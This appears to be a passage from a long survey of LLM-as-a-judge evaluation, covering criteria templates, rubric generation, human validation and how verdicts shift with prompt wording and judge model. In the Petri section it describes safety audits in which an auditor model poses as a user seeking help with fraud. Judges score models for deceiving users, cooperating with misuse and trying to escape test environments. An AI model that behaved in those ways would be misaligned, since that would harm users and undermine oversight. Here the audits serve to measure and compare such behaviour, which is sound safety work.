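Both judges ranked the systems in the same order. But Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient, by 0.15 for OpenAI's system and only 0.04 for Grok's, so subtracting a constant would not make the scores match. The lead of Gemini's system over OpenAI's was statistically significant with only one judge. On individual criteria, the judges agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

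The third test used 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and six criteria of different types. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy but only 38% to 58% of the time on the four criteria with ordered levels, though it was usually within one level. It identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. So a single template with a single judge can be reliable on one criterion and miss most errors of a particular kind on another. Rao and Callison-Burch also varied the settings with three judge models and concluded that no single set of bias controls suits all three. This weakens the case for fixing the controls permanently, although a template makes them easy to find and change.

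### Petri: the same criteria for successive models

AI safety is a good test of templates because developers want to know whether each new model behaves better than the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model plays out a scenario with the model under test, for example by posing as a user who wants help with fraud. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on a fixed list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

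In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every tested model, and three judges from different companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most dimensions. But Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because they depend on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour being scored, which is largely arbitrary. Adding scenarios that tempt models to lie would raise the average deception score even if the models stayed the same.

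Meridian Labs, which has since taken over Petri, gives more specific advice in *Interpreting Results*. Users should look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, since judges are fairly consistent within a single rubric but not perfectly calibrated across dimensions. Changing the dimensions between runs, or even rewording one partway through, invalidates the comparison, so a team that improves a rubric should rerun every model with the new version. Users can also rescore old transcripts with another judge model to separate the judge's effect from the tested model's.

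Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows how this works on a larger scale. Its audit had about 4,100 sessions per model, and the judge scored every transcript on the same several dozen dimensions, so even a conversation about personal finance got a score for political propaganda. Anthropic again treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. When it added new scenarios and dimensions, including one for attempts to escape from a test environment, it also reported older models' scores on them. That is the right way to extend a template, though it requires running the old models again. The judge was Mythos 5, a close relative of the new model and one of the models being compared, so the scores could have self-preference bias.

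SimpleAudit offers some evidence for relying on score differences between models. By default, the tool fixes the scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge and number of reruns. Its *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* reports that variation between judges largely cancels out when two models' scores are compared, and that scores settle to within about one point out of 100 after ten reruns. A judge's leniency would cancel out less fully if it varied from model to model, as in the Autorubric test.

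### Mining reusable criteria from human preferences

Someone still has to write the criteria. PReMISE, the framework that Roy and colleagues developed at Amazon, derives them from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, starting with 1,000 pairs.

1. **Extract.** For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 qualities on which the two responses differ, and scores both responses on each.
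2. **Merge.** The software groups similar criteria, and a model combines those that measure the same thing. Two criteria count as the same only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, so factual accuracy about biology stays separate from factual accuracy about databases.
3. **Repeat.** Further rounds shrink the list. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, it went from 3,151 criteria to 711.
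4. **Select.** The software drops criteria with little support and picks 20 that are common, specific and different from one another.

PReMISE then audits the result in four ways. For *structural adequacy*, three judge models vote on five properties of a well-formed criterion, such as whether it measures only one thing and whether a judge can check it from the response. *Reliability* covers whether judge models agree with each other and whether verdicts stay stable when one judge repeats them or the criteria are reworded. *Preference fit* covers how often the criteria apply, how specific they are to their source, how many distinct qualities they capture and whether they help a judge predict human preferences. For *robustness*, one model writes responses intended to score well on a criterion without serving its purpose, and another model checks which of the high-scoring ones are genuine.

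Roy and colleagues ran this audit on six sources of criteria, their own method and five earlier ones, using four preference datasets. The table shows agreement among several raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Source of criteria | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Judge fooled (%) | Criteria that apply to a typical prompt (%) | Accuracy on human preferences (%) |
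|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7 | 63 | 67.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7 | 3 | 68.7 |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2 | 40 | 68.2 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9 | 75 | 68.1 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0 | 82 | 68.2 |
| PReMISE, as mined | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4 | 58 | 65.0 |
| PReMISE, after preference repair | 3.83 | 0.499 | 43.2 | 34 | 68.6 |
| PReMISE, after robustness repair | 4.39 | 0.519 | 36.0 | 58 | 64.9 |

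No source led on every measure. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement between judges but was also the easiest to fool, so judges can agree on a criterion that doesn't measure what it should. PReMISE's main advantage was that it alone combined reasonably good results on how often its criteria applied, how specific they were and how many distinct qualities they covered.

The mined criteria had the lowest accuracy in the table, apart from their own robustness-repaired version. This is because a quality can distinguish many pairs of responses without predicting which response people prefer. Length, for example, may differ in many pairs even if the longer response wins only about half the time. The preference repair therefore keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs. This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over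 four datasets, three judge models and two prompt formats. A separate estimate of the gain in the paper's appendix is 2.8 points, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.6.

The gain mostly brought PReMISE level with competing methods, since Auto-Rubric was already at 68.7%. With the two larger judge models, the repaired criteria scored highest or tied for highest in both formats. The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with them than with no criteria. The repair also reduced the share of criteria that applied to a typical UltraFeedback prompt from 58% to 34%.

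The robustness repair rewrites criteria to close loopholes and keeps a change only if judges still agree about as well as before. It cut the rate at which judges were fooled from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no effect on agreement or accuracy. These rates are approximate, because a majority of three people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model flagged.

Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy even though only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt, which makes the result hard to interpret as evidence for reusing criteria. Its judge probably assessed quality mostly without using the criteria. If so, the accuracy figures are little help in measuring how much the criteria contribute.

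### One set of criteria across languages

A change of language is a cleaner test of reuse, because the task stays the same. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write one set of English criteria for each task, based only on a description of the task. The judge scores each text from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the software averages the scores within broader concepts such as accuracy or attribution:

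concept score = sum of its criterion scores / number of its criteria

A small neural network then learns from human-labelled English examples to turn the concept scores into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The same criteria and network also judge texts in other languages, without any labels in those languages.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful texts. Guessing would score 50%. The results below are for their largest judge model, Qwen3-235B.

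| Method | Answers based on documents, 4 languages (%) | News summaries, 8 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.7 | 70.1 |
| RocketEval, the best earlier method | 78.1 | 72.0 |
| Shared English criteria | 81.6 | 74.9 |

The shared criteria were best or tied for best in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Burmese, where they scored 67.7% and the plain prompt 70.2%. Results also varied between languages, from 64.7% for summaries in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish. A team that validated the setup in Spanish would badly overestimate how well it works in Amharic, even though the criteria improved on the alternatives in both.

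The criteria's share of the gain is less clear. When Sheth and colleagues replaced the trained network with the language model's own summing-up, the score on document-based answers fell to 77.2%, barely above the plain prompt, so most of the gain on that task came from the human labels. On summaries the untrained version scored 74.3%, which suggests the labels added little there, but the paper gives the trained version's average as 74.9% in some places and 78.9% in others. Its results for the eight languages average 74.9%. Performance levelled off after about 20% to 30% of the English training data, so the labelling is at least modest and only has to be done once.

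### When reusable criteria are too broad

The most serious problem for templates is that a criterion broad enough for thousands of cases may miss what matters in one of them. "Helpful, factual and clear" applies to almost any support answer but leaves out the exception for opened headphones. The PReMISE audit found signs of this on UltraFeedback, where the criteria from Inverse CAI and AgentEval applied slightly more often to prompts from a different dataset than to prompts from their own. They therefore captured little that was distinctive about the responses they were supposed to grade. Some researchers have concluded that criteria should be specific to each prompt, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tells its rubric-writing model not to produce generic writing advice.

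Defenders of templates can reply that they reuse the structure, and that the criteria in it can be as narrow as anyone likes. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build business software, works this way. Its judge template has three slots, for the rubric, the maximum score and the evidence, such as a screenshot. Each check has its own rubric, including one worth up to six points for the homepage layout of a community forum. All checks use the same scoring code, which leaves out any check with an unreadable reply instead of counting it as a pass or a fail. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a lighter option, which is to keep a general prompt and add a single criterion to its list of qualities.

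I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the structure, but it gives up much of the saving on validation.

Criteria written for a single task are new, so a judge may not interpret them as their author intended. Safety Research, which hosts the documentation for earlier versions of Petri, tells users who write their own dimensions to check the judge's scores by hand on a sample of transcripts. Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* recommends 100 to 1,000 representative prompts for adapting a judge beyond the stock templates. A team that fills in a template for a new task gets a working parser, reply format and scoring rule, but it still has to check whether people would agree with the judge's verdicts.

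## The case for criteria and validation built for each task

The third view is that writing the criteria and checking the verdicts against people's judgments are most of the work of building a judge, and that both have to be done again for each new task. One reason is that people often don't know their own criteria until they have read some outputs.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners experienced in building on language models use a tool called EvalGen. It suggests pass-or-fail criteria, has the user grade some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and picks the checks that best match those grades. A check can be a short program or a prompt for a judge model. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100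 tweets.

The participants' criteria changed as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

Every participant also had a rule against hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to list Nike without the symbol, while another didn't want Nike listed at all. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the symbol, and its results matched only the first participant's grades. This is a problem for reusable templates, because two people can fill the same slot with much the same words and mean different things.

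The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show whether criteria eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. The study also doesn't show that the later criteria were better. Someone who moves from "all proper nouns" to "most" may have dropped an unreasonable demand or lowered the standard to suit the model. Either way, a judge validated against the first version no longer matches what the person wants. A rubric fixed in advance is therefore provisional, and one borrowed from another task is even more so.

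### Criteria for a single question

Some researchers go further and write criteria for each question. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation that adds points for what a good reply should do and subtracts points for harmful or missing advice.

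In one conversation, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wrote 14 criteria for the reply. One gives 10 points for advising the user to work with the staff to arrange immediate transport to an emergency facility. Another deducts 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that people in labour can't perform on themselves. A judge told only to reward accurate, complete and clear replies would have to work out both criteria itself.

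Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested whether this detail helps by having several judge models compare a physician-written reply with a deliberately bad one. The judges used no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by groups of questions, or the question's own rubric. They were most accurate with the question's own rubric. Coarser criteria often produced ties because both replies met them. The design somewhat favours this result, though, because a model wrote the bad replies by following rubrics for unrelated questions. Many were probably decent replies in general but wrong for the question, which is the fault specific criteria are best at catching.

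HealthBench also helps distinguish the ability to apply criteria from the ability to write them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports its agreement figures as macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. Models scored 0.572 to 0.706 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.569 to 0.730 against one another. So a general judge model can apply physicians' criteria about as consistently as physicians do. If it could also write those criteria, the case for human work on each task would be much weaker.

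### Models that write their own criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. For each question, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Seven judge models then picked the better answer in each pair with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with the human criteria.

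| Judge model | No rubric (%) | Its own criteria (%) | Human criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. More computation didn't help, as GPT-4o mini's accuracy slipped from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics per question instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per question, chosen at random. The gap was widest on safety questions because models rarely wrote a criterion that required a refusal. On those questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones.

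One question in the benchmark asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years. The human rubric rewards a reply that notices the missing interest rate and asks for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, which suits this type of question but doesn't account for the missing rate, so the judge preferred a reply that assumed 3%.

These accuracy figures are lower than a judge would get in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is probably why two judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. They compared human and model criteria written for one question at a time, and did not test a good human rubric reused across many questions. The gap between human and model criteria is therefore strong evidence against letting a model fill in the template, but only weak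 evidence against using templates at all.

Even with human criteria, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. In some of the remaining errors, the judge identified that an answer failed an essential criterion but chose it anyway because it had a better explanation.

Model-written criteria can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without criteria to 42.9% when it wrote and applied criteria based on the question alone. When it saw sample answers before writing the criteria, accuracy rose to 66.8%. This fits with criteria drift, because seeing outputs helped the model as it had helped people. But the paper tested two judge models on two benchmarks, and in the other three combinations, criteria written with sample answers still did slightly worse than no criteria.

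The paper's remedy is to refine the criteria recursively:

1. The model reads the question and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The software discards criteria that favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's, along with near-duplicates.
4. The process repeats until it has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.
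5. The software adjusts the weights so that criteria which tend to give the same verdicts don't dominate the score.

The last step follows from a limit on how often the combined verdict can be wrong. In simplified form, it is

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2 wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights of the criteria. Each entry in μ is a criterion's average verdict, counting +1 when it favours the better answer and −1 when it favours the worse one. The matrix Σ records how much the verdicts vary and how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose there are 20 equally weighted criteria, each with an average verdict of 0.4 and a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the limit is about 20%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 86%, not much better than the 92% for a single criterion. A long rubric with overlapping criteria is therefore little more reliable than a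 short one.

With this method, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench, and its accuracy on a second benchmark with 10,200 human preferences rose from 67.1% to 73.7%. This is good evidence that a model can write useful criteria without human labels for the task. But the result depended heavily on the sample answers. Half came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when GPT-4o wrote them all, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 62.3%. The third step also assumes that the stronger model gave the better answer, so it could discard a good criterion on questions that strong models get wrong.

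### Borrowing from earlier rubrics

A middle option between writing every rubric by hand and leaving it all to a model is to learn from rubrics that people wrote for earlier questions. RubricRAG, which Dhole and Agichtein introduced in March 2026, does this in three steps.

1. The software converts the new question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to find the most similar earlier questions (20 for HealthBench).
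2. It puts those questions and their human-written rubrics into a prompt as examples.
3. A model writes a rubric for the new question, with positive and negative points.

To test the method, they scored the same replies to 300 HealthBench conversations with generated rubrics and with the physicians' own. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model saw no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with retrieved ones. The average score also moved closer to the 0.366 given by the physicians' rubrics, rising from −0.035 for rubrics written without examples to 0.408 for RubricRAG.

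Misplaced minus signs may explain part of that negative average. In the labour example, the rubric written without examples deducts five points if a reply "avoids suggesting any home management of complications", which penalises good advice. RubricRAG's version has a similar error in a 10-point criterion. It also awards points for advising a transfer and separately deducts points for failing to stress it, so one requirement counts twice. Such redundancy was common. With retrieval, generated rubrics missed 41% of physicians' criteria instead of 56%, but they were more redundant.

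RubricDuo, released in November 2026, tries to improve on this by changing what it retrieves. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) argue that a rubric's underlying requirement transfers to other tasks, but the whole rubric and its wording usually don't. Suppose a user wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The most similar earlier question might be about a family hotel for up to $300 per night, with a rubric that checks only the nightly rate. A criterion from a restaurant booking, where the total had to include a service charge for large parties, is more useful because both users need a total that includes every charge.

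The difference could change a verdict. A room at $130 a night with 12% tax and a $20 nightly fee costs about $331 for two nights. It would pass the check copied from the other hotel question, but it is over the user's budget.

RubricDuo first organises the old rubrics:

1. A model reads each criterion and names what it checks under up to six headings: domain knowledge, the task, format, constraints, general quality, and safety and policy.
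2. It groups recurring requirements into shared concepts, such as "budget compliance".
3. The software links each concept to the original criteria and questions, forming a graph.

For a new question, it then writes a rubric in two passes:

1. A model picks the relevant concepts and drafts a rubric, using similar earlier questions as examples.
2. For each draft criterion, the software finds old criteria under the same concepts, whatever their topic, and the model adapts any details that apply.

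The table shows how often a judge picked the better answer with each rubric. The last column tests transfer, since the methods could draw only on RubricBench's old rubrics to write new ones for HealthBench. On HealthBench, ties counted as errors.

| Source of the rubric | RubricBench (%) | HealthBench (%) | HealthBench, using RubricBench's rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from the question alone | 47.08 | 40.00 | 41.40 |
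| RubricRAG | 50.65 | 47.63 | 44.84 |
| RubricDuo | 53.34 | 52.03 | 47.90 |
| People | 75.11 | 56.08 | – |

RubricDuo's old rubrics from general tasks raised accuracy on health questions by 6.5 points, while its old health rubrics raised it by 12. So some knowledge about evaluation transfers between domains, but examples from the right domain helped nearly twice as much. People wrote all the old rubrics, 917 for RubricBench and 1,000 for HealthBench.

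The evidence that requirements transfer better than wording is weaker than the headline gain suggests. RubricBench's test set had only 230 questions, so the rise from 47.08% to 53.34% is about 14 questions, and it closed just 22% of the gap to human rubrics. When Deng and colleagues kept the two passes but replaced the graph with an ordinary search of old questions and criteria, accuracy was 53.00%, a difference of less than one question. The gain also nearly disappeared with the newest model they tried as the rubric writer, which scored 54.88% from the question alone and 55.85% with RubricDuo. Requirements may well transfer better than wording, but organising old rubrics by requirement made little measurable difference here.

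### How often researchers validate their judges

Most researchers who use an LLM judge don't report checking it against human evaluation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 8% validated an LLM judge this way.

This figure appears to be a share of all the papers, many from before LLM judges were common, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, repeat it as a share of the papers that used a judge. In 2025, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, which suggests that about a third of those using a judge validated it. That is much better than 8%, but about two-thirds still reported no validation. Some of these presumably relied on earlier results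 such as MT-Bench, assuming that validation on one task carries over to another. The same analysis found that judges can match people's views of overall quality while agreeing poorly with them on specific criteria such as fluency, so validating only overall scores may not be enough.

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, published up to January 2026. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any kind of bias, and none tested whether the judge stayed stable over time. In 27 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. Li and colleagues warn that a judge from the same family as the model it evaluates may share that model's gaps in medical knowledge and miss the errors those gaps cause.

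### The cost of validation

The main objection to building criteria and validation for each task is the amount of work, but a team can limit that work by writing one rubric for all the questions that fall under the same policy and checking it on a sample. The objection is stronger against requiring human criteria for every question, since a support chatbot may answer thousands of different questions a day and nobody can write a rubric for each one.

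The right sample size depends on the sample's purpose. One participant in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everyone look at at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. That may be enough to expose the most common problems, but not to measure a judge's accuracy. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for a simple pass-or-fail judge.

| What the team measures | Result | Plausible range |
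|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 20 outputs | 18 correct (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Agreement on 100 outputs | 90 correct (90%) | 83% to 94% |
| Bad outputs caught, out of 10 | 8 caught (80%) | 49% to 94% |
| Bad outputs caught, out of 50 | 40 caught (80%) | 67% to 89% |

The third row describes the usual difficulty. If one output in ten is bad, 100 random labels include only about ten failures, too few to distinguish a judge that catches half of them from one that catches nearly all. A team can include more failures by looking for them. EvalGen, for example, estimates which ungraded outputs are likely to be bad and uses those estimates to choose what the user sees next. For one narrow criterion, a reasonable minimum is about 100 labels, including plenty of failures, which is at the bottom of the range Google recommends for adapting a judge. The team then has to measure accuracy on good and bad outputs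 separately, because the share of failures in the labeled set no longer matches real use.

The time this takes varies widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers in easier pairs and 10.4 minutes in harder ones. At that rate, 100 hard comparisons would take one person more than 17 hours. Deciding whether a short reply states the right returns deadline should take seconds, so teams can save a lot of time by turning a broad question about quality into a few narrow ones.

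Labels also don't guarantee a good judge. Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen with 16 graded outputs for each of two tasks. On product descriptions, the checks it chose caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, they caught only a third of the bad outputs. An automated method that had all the labels did no better on either task, so more labels alone would probably not have solved the problem. But without labels, a team wouldn't have known how poor the checks were. Labels can also help correct a judge's scores, so they are useful for more than deciding whether a judge passes or fails.

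A deeper objection is that human labels are unreliable. Feng and colleagues found that people's preferences were inconsistent on about a third of difficult pairs, compared with nearly a quarter for the best models. They also found that judges were 16.1% less inconsistent on single pairs when they wrote their own rubrics first. But a judge that consistently rewards an invented interest rate is still wrong, and RubricBench shows that model-written rubrics can lead to this kind of error. When people disagree, a team should collect more than one label per output so that it has a human baseline for the judge.

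Validation should also depend on what happens if the judge is wrong. Li and colleagues propose three levels of validation for healthcare. A panel at one site is enough for research and teaching, where errors don't reach patients directly. Judges that support clinical work under human review need specialists from several sites and recalibration every quarter. Judges that could directly influence a patient's care need validation at several institutions and continuous monitoring.

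## How much a verdict depends on the wording, the judge model and the task

The case for templates depends on a good prompt staying mostly effective when a team switches judge models. That is reasonable to expect if the wording largely determines the verdicts. If the model matters more, a team needs to validate the template again for each new judge. And if the best judge or prompt varies by task, both templates and universal judges need new labels.

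Wording changes range from swapping a word for a synonym, to adding instructions and examples, to changing the criteria themselves. RubricBench showed that better criteria can raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Most direct comparisons of wording and model test smaller changes that leave the requested judgment the same.

### Ten models with different prompts and scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared design choices across 10 reasoning models in October 2026. In two of their tasks, the models rated how positive or how toxic a sentence is. Ten people had rated each of the 501 sentiment sentences from 1 to 7, and 15 people had rated each of the 521 toxicity sentences on the same scale. The study ran each model with three prompts (a bare instruction, a short prompt with examples, and a long one that described every score) and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100),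 which made 120 designs per task.

The third task was to decide whether an answer to a very difficult exam question was correct, given the verified answer. There were 600 answers and 60 designs, which combined 10 models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort.

Most designs came close to the human ratings. After conversion to the 7-point scale, a judge's average score differed from people's by a mean of 0.11 points (0.07 for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity). Scores that were too high partly cancel those that were too low in that figure, so the typical gap on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. On the exam answers, the judges were right 96.5% of the time.

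That accuracy is partly circular. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as the correct label when at least 90% of the designs gave it, which labelled 553 of the 600 answers. They labelled the other 47 by hand, and on those the judges were right only 64.4% of the time.

The table shows the average effect of changing one part of the design while keeping the rest fixed. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer.

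| What changes | Sentiment (points) | Toxicity (points) | Accuracy on exam answers (percentage points) | Leniency on exam answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 18.1 |
| Reasoning effort | – | – | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 23.2 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the judge model is the main source of variation. The results for exam answers support this, but those for toxicity ratings are less clear, because the rating scale had a larger average effect than the model. Most of the scale's effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. Without that scale, the model's effect (0.15) is only slightly larger than the prompt's (0.13).

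No model was best in every case. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 had the highest agreement with people of the ten models in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked ninth in two others. A team that picks its judge from a ranking made with someone else's prompt could easily pick the wrong judge for its own prompt.

### How accuracy can hold while leniency moves

Detailed prompts lowered leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. The approximate error counts calculated from the published percentages show how this happened.

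| | Bare prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Wrong answers passed | 330 | 249 |
| Right answers failed | 76 | 226 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 52.4% |

With the long prompt, the judges passed fewer wrong answers but failed about three times as many right ones. Total errors rose by only 69 in 12,000 verdicts, so accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The long prompt told judges to fail a response for one critical error even if its final answer looked plausible, which probably explains much of the extra strictness.

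Switching judge models could have a larger effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a leniency of 97.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra 41.1%, a difference of 56.1 points, although their accuracies were 94.1% and 95.6%. Leniency can exaggerate the practical difference because it is a share of a small number of errors, but the difference still matters to anyone using the verdicts to score a model. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 3.7 Flash would overstate the share of correct answers by about 5.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Terra would understate it by about 0.8. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the Gemini judge's leniency may be self-preference bias.

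### Why subjective tasks are more sensitive

Changing a single design choice moved a judge's average by more than 0.2 points in 28% of comparisons for toxicity but only 3% for sentiment. People also agreed less about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 compared with 0.86 for sentiment.

This is probably because subjective tasks have more borderline cases. Nearly any judge will give an obviously harmless sentence the lowest toxicity score, whatever the prompt. A mild stereotype might get a 2 or a 4, depending on how the judge interprets "toxic", which varies with both the prompt and the model. Detailed prompts help by defining the boundaries. They raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity, but left it at about 0.96 on sentiment, where most judges already interpreted the scale correctly.

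Similarly, on the exam answers, two designs that differed only in their model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers and 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined ambiguous answers as those on which the designs disagreed.

### The same prompt can help one judge and hurt another

A template would still be a good investment if the best prompt for one judge were also the best for others. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that it often isn't. They tested nine prompting strategies, such as adding graded examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, on four open models in 27 languages, and collected more than a million scores from 1 to 5. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores went with each factor:

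η² = variation associated with the factor / total variation

The judge model accounted for 8.7% of the variation and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the interaction between them, meaning that a strategy's effect depended on the judge. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. On mathematics, the interaction accounted for more of the variation (29.7%) than the judge model did (22.2%).

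These figures measure changes in scores, not necessarily errors. Most of the texts were reference answers written by people, so nearly all deserved high marks. Gemma 3 also gave unusually low scores with the plainest prompt, averaging 2.29 on question answering, which accounts for some of the interaction. Still, if a strategy can raise one judge's scores and lower another's, a team can't assume that a prompt tuned for one judge will work for another.

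The judge's 8.7% looks small next to a figure in *CyclicJudge* (2026), where differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in an MT-Bench result at the default settings. But the first figure is about single scores and the second is about averages. In simplified form,

variance of an average score = variance between questions / number of questions + variance between judges

If the variance between questions is 1 and the variance between judges is 0.1, the judge accounts for 9% of the variance in single scores. Averaging over MT-Bench's 80 questions cuts the question variance to 0.0125 and raises the judge's share to 89%. Adding questions makes a benchmark more precise but does not correct for a judge that is too lenient.

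Subtracting a constant from a lenient judge's scores corrects only part of its disagreement with other judges. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models from different providers scored the same calls, and differences between the models accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. About half of this (33.4% of the total) was a consistent difference between providers, which a constant could remove. The rest (32.2%) varied from call to call.

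### Rewording a question without changing it

Judges can change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so if a verdict changes after a small change in wording, the wording may not be the cause. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 questions and found that 44.7% of the variance in their pointwise scores came from differences between repeats.

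Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, control for this. They took 880 items from datasets with human labels and gave each one to 25 judges in two wordings. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". They also repeated a prompt unchanged, then calculated

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

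A negative result means that rewording the prompt changed more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. For example, when rating the coherence of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% of the time across wordings, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points.

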